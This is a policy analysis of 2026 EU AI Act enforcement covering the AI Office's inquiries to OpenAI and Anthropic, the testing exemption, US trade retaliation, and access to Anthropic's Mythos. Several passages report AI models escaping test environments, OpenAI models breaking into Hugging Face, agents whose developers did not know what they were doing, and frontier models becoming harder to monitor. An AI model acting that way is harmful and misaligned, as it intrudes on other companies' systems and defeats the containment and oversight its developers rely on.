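On the same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as also reporting that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office sent its requests because it found these documents insufficient. That would explain why the Office moved from informal talks to formal questions. It would also have had a legal reason to do so, because insufficient answers to a formal request entitle it to evaluate a model for compliance,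 which gaps in volunteered documents do not.

### Requests for information and formal investigations

The AI Office's requests for information are only a possible first step towards a formal case, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that they do not establish that anyone has broken the law. Several headlines in October announced an "investigation" of the two companies, which was true in the ordinary sense that the Office was trying to find out what had happened.

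Virkkunen's remarks in November suggest that the Commission had not yet opened the formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. Asked what might come next, she told journalists that the Commission always begins by requesting information, but that it was "also possible" to start investigations.

### The further questions of 6 November

On Friday 6 November the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic again, this time specifically about the incidents. Virkkunen revealed this the following week to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon. The accounts in ECO and Diário de Notícias, together with a Commission spokesperson's statement that Uuk summarises, show that the AI Office asked:

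- how many incidents there had been, and which of them had affected Europe;
- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. Other developers had also had incidents, and companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

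This points to a weakness in the reporting rules. The code's deadlines run only from the day a company learns that its model was involved, so a company that doesn't notice an intrusion by its own agents misses no deadline, however long the intrusion lasts. The last question on the list concerns the same weakness, since a developer whose models are harder to monitor will probably discover fewer incidents.

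The questions about Europe and about particular models could also help the Commission show that the Act applies. For the July incidents, that may depend on whether they affected the EU market and whether the models were already on sale.

Uuk reported on 24 November that the Commission was still gathering information about incidents. Virkkunen was also raising them in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, warning that such incidents often crossed borders and were likely to happen again. The Commission has not announced any evaluation, order or fine in response to the incidents.

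### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they are placed on the market. The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) similarly excepts models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Read literally, these provisions leave a model outside the Act until the provider releases it, even if it does damage during a test.

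Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release, so incidents in test environments may escape regulation. He sees this as a gap in Europe's protection that the Digital Services Act does little to fill, because an unreleased model is usually not part of a platform or search engine covered by that law. Other lawyers told Euronews that the AI Act's exemption covers testing, according to Constantin.

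An official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face, the Act would apply. Punto Informatico expects this broad interpretation to lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

The official's test does not appear in the Act in those words, but the Commission can support it with several provisions:

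- *Article 2(8) itself:* the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test becomes one once the model is acting on real companies' systems. The companies could reply that the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system to gather data, which doesn't describe an accidental escape.
- *Article 55:* providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The recitals also mention serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model.
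- *Article 52:* the duty to notify the Commission of a most advanced model applies while the provider is still developing it, as the European Commission points out.

Virkkunen has also argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The code and the Commission's guidelines both support this. The code's signatories must protect their models and infrastructure along "the entire lifecycle of the model", as ASIS International notes, and the guidelines start that life cycle at pre-training.

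But neither the code nor the guidelines can extend the scope of the Act, and the recitals cannot override an article. By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to particular ways of meeting their legal duties. If Article 2(8) means that they had no such duties during a test, the Commission cannot fine them for breaking the code.

One way to reconcile the exemption with the life-cycle duties is to read them as imposing no duties for a model that a company never releases, but requiring the company, once it releases a model, to show that it also managed the risks during development. This reading would not help the Commission with an incident involving a model that the company never places on the market.

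The Commission's position would also make it harder to fine a company for the poor security that let a model escape. If the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes and affects the EU market, the company failed to contain it while the exemption still applied. The Commission could then require the company to report the incident and reduce the remaining risk, but to fine it for the security failure, the Commission would need the broader argument that Article 55 already applied during development.

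The dispute may not matter for every model involved in the incidents, because Article 2(8) exempts only testing done before a model reaches the market. If OpenAI or Anthropic was testing a new version of a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission could cite its guidelines on model life cycles to argue that the new version counted as the model already on the market. Either company would have a much stronger claim to the exemption for a model from a new pre-training run.

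The companies could also argue that, although the duties already applied to new models, the Commission cannot fine them for their conduct in the July incidents because it did not yet have the power to impose fines. This defence would not protect a company that continued the same practices after the Commission gained that power or misled the AI Office in its answers.

### What the dispute means for models used only in-house

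The dispute also affects models that a company keeps for its own staff. Before offering its most capable model to customers, a developer may use it internally for months, for example to write software or do research on the next model. Some models may never go on sale. The following table compares a literal reading of the exemption with what the Commission has said so far.

| Situation | Literal reading of the exemption | Commission's position |
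|---|---|---|
| A new model stays inside its test environment | Not covered | Rules not applied during the test, although the guidelines expect risk assessment from pre-training |
| A new model escapes from a test and affects the EU market | Not covered | Covered |
| A provider tests a model already on the EU market | Covered | Covered |
| A company uses an unreleased model only in-house | Not covered unless the use counts as placing it on the market | Covered if essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU |

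The last case is the hardest to judge. If an unreleased model writes much of the code that runs a chatbot, the Commission could call that process essential to the product. Research on a future model has a weaker link to anything the company sells, even though it may be the most dangerous internal use.

If the literal reading prevails, a developer could keep such a model unreleased and avoid the duties to evaluate it, protect it against theft and report incidents involving it. The AI Office could still question the company about the models it sells, but might learn of an incident involving an internal model only if the company volunteered the information or the press reported it. On the Commission's reading, the duties would apply as soon as the model escaped and affected the EU market. That would give the company a legal reason to contain the model, but the AI Office might still have no power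 to check the company's precautions before an escape.

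## American opposition and its effect on enforcement

The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic put the Commission closer to a dispute with the American government, which has threatened tariffs over European digital rules since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Most of these threats concern digital taxes and two other EU laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Despite the threats, the Commission has continued to fine American companies, including Google in July 2026. A fine under the AI Act is therefore plausible, but the case would be harder to bring.

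### What the American government has objected to

The DSA governs how online platforms handle illegal content and risks such as disinformation, and American officials call it censorship. The DMA restricts how a few very large platforms treat their competitors and business customers. American officials call it discriminatory because most of those platforms are American. The AI Act's model rules have a different purpose, but some companies, such as Google, come under all three laws because they run large platforms and also train frontier models.

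When Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation in February 2025, his examples from EU law were the DSA and the data protection rules. Later that month the White House threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations, and named the DMA and the DSA in its explanation.

The clearest American attack on the model rules came in April 2025, when the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the Code of Practice. Fortune had reported in March that the administration saw the AI Act as anti-innovation and anti-American. The letter could not have caused the concessions in the code's third draft, which the experts had published the month before. The final text kept the main safety commitments and restored some of the duties on fundamental rights, so the letter had little visible effect.

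The EU and the United States settled their tariff dispute in a joint statement in August 2025. They promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies would charge large internet firms for carrying their traffic. The statement does not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA. Bade writes in *Trump droht der EU mit weiteren Zöllen* that the agreement left digital regulation unresolved. The American government can therefore argue that a particular rule is an unjustified barrier, while the Commission can reply that the EU never agreed to change its laws.

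In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States, accusing them of promoting censorship. The restrictions concerned the Digital Services Act (DSA). Breton had also been the commissioner in charge of the AI Act, but the department objected to his role in the DSA.

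The AI Act as a whole also came under pressure. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025), citing the Financial Times, attributes the plans to pause parts of the Act to months of lobbying by large American technology companies, the Trump administration and European industry groups. But the Commission's proposal did not change the duties that fall mainly on American developers, so any request by the American government for relief from those duties in particular was unsuccessful.

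In 2026 the threats again concerned other measures. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. In November the State Department opposed an EU-wide digital levy, according to a Politico report cited by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The levy would apply to companies with a global turnover above €750 million, including at least €50 million in Europe.

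No American company had yet received a fine under the model rules, and most of the largest developers had signed the code, which may explain why the rules attracted less attention. The first fine could change that. The boundary between the laws is also less clear for AI products than for models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X in January 2026 over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. American officials could present action against an AI developer as another case of the censorship or discrimination the administration already complains about.

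### The Google fine of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA in two decisions. It fined the company €460 million for displaying its own shopping, hotel and transport services more prominently than competitors' in search results, and €430 million for restricting how app developers could offer customers cheaper deals outside the Google Play store (Ziady, 2026, *Europe fines Google $1 billion for ‘harming’ rivals*). Google had 60 days to change these practices or face further penalties.

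The Commission knew that the fine might provoke retaliation. Two days earlier, 25 American lawmakers had urged Trump to act against Europe's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*) by opening a trade investigation into the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The American government was also preparing new tariffs to replace expiring ones (Euronews, 2026, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*).

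Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the Google fine created "massive uncertainty" for American exporters and put the 2025 trade deal at risk, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). He also accused the EU of using the DMA for "de facto forced technology transfer". Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants* quotes him saying that real dialogue "can only take place during a ceasefire". Bade reported that he was willing to negotiate if the EU lifted the fines.

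The next day Trump wrote that the EU would "pay a very big price" and that he would "immediately initiate" an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to AFP's *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*. Section 301 lets the American government impose tariffs in response to foreign trade practices it considers unfair. According to RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), Trump listed what he said Europe had taken from Apple, Meta, Amazon and Google. The list included no company that only develops AI.

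The Google decision fits a pattern. The Commission's fines on American technology companies since Trump's return include:

| Date | Company and fine | Law | American reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple, €500 million; Meta, €200 million | DMA | The White House called the fines extortion |
| September 2025 | Google, €2.95 billion | Competition law | Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation |
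| December 2025 | X, €120 million | DSA | The State Department announced the visa bans later that month |
| July 2026 | Google, €890 million | DMA | Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation and tariffs |

American pressure may still affect the timing and size of fines. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner reportedly held up the Google decision for several days because of the tariff talks. The July 2026 fine was also small for a company of Google's size, at about a quarter of 1 per cent of the 2025 revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which was roughly $400 billion. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 per cent of revenue. The Commission weighs the gravity and length of a breach, so a small fine does not prove that it feared retaliation.

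Trump's threat has so far had less effect than his words suggested. Mason explained in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that a new investigation would take months, although Trump could revive a dormant one into European digital taxes. On 28 November, a lobbyist's column in Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to formally open the investigation.

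The American government proposed new tariffs on the EU that week, but it based them on industrial overcapacity, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026). LB.ua reported that it planned to keep the rates no higher than those agreed in its trade deals. For most European goods, the ceiling is the 15 per cent agreed in 2025.

### How far the Google case applies to the AI Act

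The Commission enforces both laws, and Virkkunen announced the Google decision together with Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner. A month after Trump's threat, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers, including American ones, so the threat did not stop the Commission from beginning to enforce the AI Act. But such requests place little burden on a company, and a fine would be a stronger test of whether the threat affects enforcement.

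The evidence would be harder to gather than in the Google case. The DMA prohibits particular practices that investigators can observe, such as a company favouring its own services in search results. Article 55 of the AI Act leaves the method of assessing systemic risks largely open. To show that a developer's tests were inadequate, the Commission would need scarce technical staff. For the July incidents, it would first have to establish that the Act applied.

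The Google investigation also began in March 2024, 28 months before the fine. If the Commission opened an AI Act case in December 2026 and took as long, it would decide in April 2029, after Trump's term ends. A case could be shorter, for example if a developer refused to answer a request. But this timetable suggests that the American government would most immediately influence whether the Commission opens a case and how it investigates.

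European hotel, travel and shopping sites had a commercial reason to press for the Google decision. Few companies have a similar reason to press for a penalty under Article 55, because it protects the public from dangers that may never materialise. Many European firms also build on American models and would suffer if the Commission withdrew one from the market.

The American government could retaliate by limiting access to models as well as by raising tariffs. In June 2026 it restricted access to two Anthropic models for users outside the United States, although not in response to European enforcement. If the Commission ordered a model off the market, European companies would suffer a similar loss of access. The Google case is therefore better evidence that the Commission might fine an American developer than that it would order a frontier model withdrawn.

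### Will the Commission keep to dialogue?

The Commission seems likely to avoid fines. Before enforcement began, an official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. If a developer changes its practices voluntarily, the Commission, which has few specialists, gets a result without a court case or a tariff threat.

Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* provides more direct evidence that American pressure matters. Relaying a Financial Times report, it says that Trump's threats influenced how the Commission handled American cases over the preceding 18 months and exposed internal disagreements about how firmly to enforce the rules. An unnamed European official said they were "not stupid" and avoided needless provocations in technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied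 that geopolitical pressure stopped it from opening investigations into American companies. These accounts are compatible if the Commission opens cases but handles them more cautiously.

Dialogue does not rule out a penalty. When the Commission fined Google, it said a "constructive dialogue" had already led the company to begin changing some practices. The promise of dialogue with AI developers is therefore a better guide to how enforcement will start than to whether it will end in a fine.

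The opposite forecast is that Americans' concern about AI will make it easier for Europe to act. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited in the Financial Times and summarised by Uuk. About two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres in a New York Times/Siena poll reported in The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of the year.

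American lawmakers and companies were also growing more concerned about dangerous models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, lawmakers proposed requiring developers to have a "kill switch" for suspending or shutting down a model that posed severe risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. The American government would find it harder to dismiss a European safety case as an attack on innovation if American lawmakers and developers were asking for similar precautions.

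But people who worry about AI do not necessarily support European regulation. Much of the opposition to data centres is about electricity bills, which Article 55 does not affect. A member of Congress can favour a kill switch and still object when a foreign regulator fines an American company. The president can also open a Section 301 investigation without a new law. The Townhall column argues that a hostile Congress gives Trump more reason to focus on measures he can take alone, so the midterms could make trade retaliation more likely.

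The midterms have probably reduced the political risk of investigating an American developer more than the risk of fining one. A case about concealed incidents or misleading answers would be easier to defend in the United States than one about copyright, and easier to prove than one about the quality of safety tests. The Commission's most likely next step is still to ask further questions or seek access to a model, because either could produce the evidence needed for a fine.

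### The search for a global agreement

Virkkunen had been looking for an international agreement before the midterms. At a conference in Brussels on 29 September, she acknowledged that the United States did not want international regulation, but said that the EU would keep seeking agreements on AI safety and security. Mitk, an Armenian news site, reports that the EU had supported a proposal for an international safety body the week before. Finland and Norway led the proposal, and 20 other countries signed it. Trump had rejected concerns about existential risk from AI as a hoax.

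On 16 November, the Financial Times' *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026) reported that the EU was again seeking a global pact on AI. The EU hoped that Trump's weaker position after the midterms and voters' hostility to large technology companies would make a pact easier to reach. Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to raise the subject with Congress, but warned that progress would take time. Virkkunen said she was already raising the year's incidents in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

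EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin that month, with contributions from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who warns of its dangers, and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive. The leaders planned to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

UA.News reported in *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* that Hungary's technology minister called on the EU on 1 December to take a common position and initiate a global agreement on AI safety. Hungary had already proposed placing outside evaluators in laboratories that develop advanced models. France and Estonia also wanted international cooperation on safety, while Germany's digital minister stressed that Europe needed to catch up in developing such models.

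Trump is not the only obstacle. Congress can hold hearings and pass laws, but the president conducts negotiations with other countries. According to the Brussels Times analysis of the Xi-Trump summit, China has its own reason to resist a slowdown because its developers are closing the gap with American ones. The two governments agreed on a line for reporting AI emergencies, but neither showed any intention to slow down, and Europe was not part of their talks.

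A pact could support the model rules if governments used it to share incident reports, agree on methods for testing dangerous capabilities and let evaluators in one country use results from another. That would help the AI Office with its shortage of specialists and with incidents that begin outside Europe. Common international duties would also weaken the American complaint that the EU singles out American companies.

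In September 2024 the EU, the United States and Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which sets broad principles and lets governments decide how to apply them. The Commission planned to implement it in the EU mainly through the AI Act. A safety pact of the same kind would have practical effect only with the Act's rules for models, or something like them.

The greater danger to the rules is a narrow agreement that the EU accepts to include the United States. American negotiators might ask the Commission to treat American safety tests as sufficient, or to leave incidents involving American companies to American authorities. If those tests were less demanding than Article 55, developers would still have duties under EU law, but the Commission would have promised not to enforce them fully.

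The agreement's legal effect would depend on its form. A political declaration cannot change the AI Act, although it could influence which cases the Commission pursues. A binding treaty would take precedence over the Act where the two conflicted, but the Council would have to conclude it and Parliament would have to consent. The Commission therefore could not formally trade away the systemic-risk duties on its own. It could, however, postpone difficult cases while it negotiated, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from ordinary caution. In September Virkkunen said that the Commission would continue to enforce its own rules while it sought an agreement.

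## Whether the EU rules have changed what frontier developers do

A law can change what companies do before anyone pays a fine. The AI Act's model rules have influenced a frontier developer if they led it to adopt a practice, keep one it would have dropped, or extend one beyond Europe, and it probably wouldn't have done so without them. Anthropic's tests of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon don't count, because it was running such tests before the Act passed.

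The clearest effect so far is on what developers tell the European Commission. Signatories of the Code of Practice have to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each new model, which they previously did not have to give any regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission about the July 2026 incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted by Financial Express. There is much less evidence that the rules changed how companies test, secure or release their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published six months before the Commission gained enforcement powers, it was too early to assess how the code and similar rules affect developers' risk management.

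### The Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect", by which EU rules spread to other countries without a treaty. The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers, so few global companies want to leave its market. A company that must meet a strict European rule may find it cheaper to sell one product everywhere than to make two. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the AI Act with two other sets of AI standards, says that firms standardise on the strictest regime that applies to them. Other governments may later copy the rule, sometimes because companies that already comply want their competitors to bear the same costs.

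The effect is strongest where a company cannot easily treat Europe separately. For frontier models, this varies by duty:

- *Training* is hard to divide, because a company rarely trains a large model twice. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, read the code's copyright restrictions as applying to training data from any country.
- *Security* is also hard to divide. A thief who copies the weights from a badly protected American data centre has the same model that Europeans use.
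- *Evaluations* tell a company about the model wherever it sells it. But the company can release the model in the United States first and finish the tests it needs for Europe afterwards.
- *Safeguards on use*, such as filters and identity checks, can differ from country to country.
- *Reports to the AI Office* need not change anything outside Europe.

A developer that dislikes the rules can make a separate European version, release its model later in Europe or stay out. The last two options also hurt European firms that build on the model, which weakens the EU's bargaining position. *Streit um KI-Souveränität in Europa* describes a dispute in autumn 2026 over Europe's dependence on foreign models. Ursula von der Leyen argued in September that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it. Arthur Mensch of Mistral replied that building only applications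 on foreign models would leave Europe with "leftovers". If Europe takes von der Leyen's course, it will lose more by excluding an American model, and developers will know this.

### Safety frameworks before and after August 2025

Most of the practices in the code's safety chapter began with the companies. In July 2023, leading American developers promised the White House that they would protect their models' weights and have outsiders test the models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the five in the table below, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025.

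| Developer | First public framework | Notable change around the start of the model rules | Explanation other than the EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 | A new Californian law required one |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025 | Moved the subject to its usage policies |
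| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Added harmful manipulation in September 2025 | Its own research on manipulation |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025 | Published a final version in August 2025 | The Seoul promise, which it was late in keeping |
| Meta | February 2025 | Published its first framework, on cyber, chemical and biological risks | The Seoul promise |

Google DeepMind's new threshold for harmful manipulation is the strongest candidate for a change prompted by the EU rules. The final code of practice named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Google signed it, and two months later Google DeepMind added the threshold to its safety framework, which applies to its models everywhere. But the company presented the addition as a result of its own research, and it may have planned the change anyway.

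Three months before the final code was published, OpenAI removed a risk from its main safety policy. By signing the code, it committed to assess that same risk. If OpenAI now assesses it thoroughly, the code has probably changed its practice, but the evidence would be in its reports to the AI Office.

xAI's final framework came out less than three weeks after the model rules took effect. That timing fits European influence, but xAI had promised the document for the spring. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) presents a similar problem. It counted at least 12 companies with frameworks and found that more than half had announced theirs in 2025, the year of the code. Many of these companies were meeting the February deadline from Seoul. They could also read drafts of the code from November 2024, so the two causes overlap.

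No published study appears to have scored the frameworks against the final code. The closest is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which campaigns for strict enforcement of the model rules. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

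The code covers several of the areas where companies were weakest. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although the code requires criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. Most scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, but signatories must search for systemic risks beyond the four named ones. Measures against loss of control were mostly research plans. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

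These scores suggest that the code had not transformed companies' public frameworks by the end of 2025. They are weaker evidence about compliance, because several of the frameworks were older than the code and the study measured only what companies promised in public. Signatories have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could have improved its framework considerably without outsiders noticing.

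An effect of the EU rules may be easier to find in the security of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly and had done least to keep the one on securing weights. The code sets a minimum level of protection, and the AI Office asked about security in its first requests for information. A developer that has since improved its security would find it harder to attribute the change to voluntary promises. But the Commission has not published the answers to the AI Office's requests.

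If the rules are influential, they should also change the practices of companies that trail the leaders more than those of the leaders, whose policies the code largely copied. xAI and the smaller signatories are therefore better test cases than Anthropic. Meta might have been the best test case, but it refused to sign the code, so it can choose its own way of meeting Article 55.

### Models and products withheld from Europe

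The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, compared when 375 large language models became available in the United States, the EU and Britain between June 2018 and May 2026. According to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, companies delayed or withheld at least 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. GovAI found 68 such cases, apparently counting the EU and Britain separately, and identified regulation as the main cause of 56.

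Data protection was the main regulatory obstacle to releases, and models that handle images, sound or video had more trouble than text models. Meta had the largest share of EU releases delayed or withheld, at 26 per cent. The web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, in May 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. GovAI expected any effect of the Act on releases to show only in the coming years. Releases were also delayed in Britain, which has data protection rules similar to the EU's but no equivalent of the AI Act. This is further evidence that companies had reasons other than the Act for the delays.

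The study partly supports the market-size theory. Most releases in the sample had no recorded European delay. When a company launches the same model in both markets at once, any test it must finish before the European launch also comes before the American one. But if the company delays the European launch, it can put off that work without making its other customers wait.

Companies rarely cite the model rules when explaining particular delays. In July 2024 Meta withheld its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, from the EU. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta's complaint was about data protection, not the AI Act, and that it still planned to offer a larger text-only model in Europe.

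In 2024, OpenAI reportedly blamed the AI Act for delaying ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in the EU. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that press reports pointed to the Act's ban on systems that infer emotions, but that this ban covers only workplaces and schools. OpenAI released the feature across the EU in October 2024. The episode shows that uncertainty about the Act can delay a product, but the provision at issue bans certain uses of AI and is not one of the rules for models with systemic risk.

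By autumn 2026, Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires it to let competing products work with its devices. It claimed that regulators had rejected all its proposals, according to Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026). The Commission replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", and that the company had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, according to a Reuters report quoted in OSnews' *Once again, Apple blatantly lies about the EU’s DMA*.

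Google blocked Gemini Spark, an assistant that carries out tasks on the web, in the EU and several neighbouring countries without giving a reason. Constantin (2026) notes in *Google adds three features to its AI plans* that these countries include Switzerland and Britain, where the AI Act does not apply. Google may treat Europe as one region, so the Act could still be the reason, but the block is weak evidence for that.

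No frontier developer is known to have cited the systemic-risk duties as its reason for withholding a model from Europe. This counts against the claim that Article 55 is keeping models out of Europe. It is also what one would expect if the duties had not yet burdened developers much.

### European access to Mythos

The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos is a more direct test of the EU's bargaining power. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access because the model could find and exploit software flaws. diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* reports that about 40 partner organisations got access, including Amazon, Apple and Google. The UK AI Security Institute also got access, but no EU authority did.

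On 7 May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that Anthropic had to be transparent and reduce the risks of its services. Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026) adds that the Commission signalled the AI Office could demand access to models such as Mythos from August. Four days later Regnier praised OpenAI for offering access to its models unprompted, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. The EU received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber that month.

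The Commission had to persuade the American government as well as Anthropic. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, relaying CNBC, reports that European access to Mythos needed American government approval. American officials had at first opposed sharing the model with foreign governments, to keep their country's technological lead.

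In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, but the two sides still had to agree on the terms. One open question was what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through it. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers to comply.

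The Commission objected that US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory", according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Euronews, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States lifted the controls within three weeks and that access began to return on 1 July. Foreign institutions still had to wait for Mythos.

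ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The British institute did not get 5.1 either, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

The AI Office's power to demand access may have helped, since the agreement came five weeks after the office gained it. But Anthropic had made its offer in May, before the office had that power, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" rather than a legal demand. The British institute had no power to compel Anthropic, yet it received the first version five months before ENISA received any version. The institute's technical reputation and existing relationship with the company seem to have mattered more than legal authority.

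ENISA's access also differs from supervision by the AI Office, because ENISA can use the model to learn what attackers might do but does not enforce Article 55. Anthropic's statement of 12 June lists the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations among those that had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, but mentions no EU body.

The Commission now has a better legal argument for demanding access than it had in the spring. Anthropic could have argued that Mythos Preview, which went mostly to American organisations, was not on the EU market. That would be harder to argue about Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public. The AI Office could ask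 to evaluate the model without those safeguards. But if the US government forbade Anthropic to comply, the company would have to break either American or European law.

### California and New York

The Brussels effect can also work through other governments' laws. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the first American state law aimed at frontier developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December and takes effect in January 2027. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the two laws as nearly identical, with higher penalties in New York for repeated violations.

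| | Article 55 and the code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which a model is covered | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
| Testing | Required, to the state of the art | Company describes its own method and must follow it | As in California |
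| Models used only in-house | Not explicitly covered | Covered | Covered |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Power to order a model off the market | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

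The EU's duties are generally stricter than those in the state laws, which mainly require a large developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, but let the developer decide how demanding that policy is. The state laws are clearer, however, about models used only inside a company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that both state laws require these policies to address the risks of internal use. A developer that avoided the EU's duties by never releasing a model could still have duties in California.

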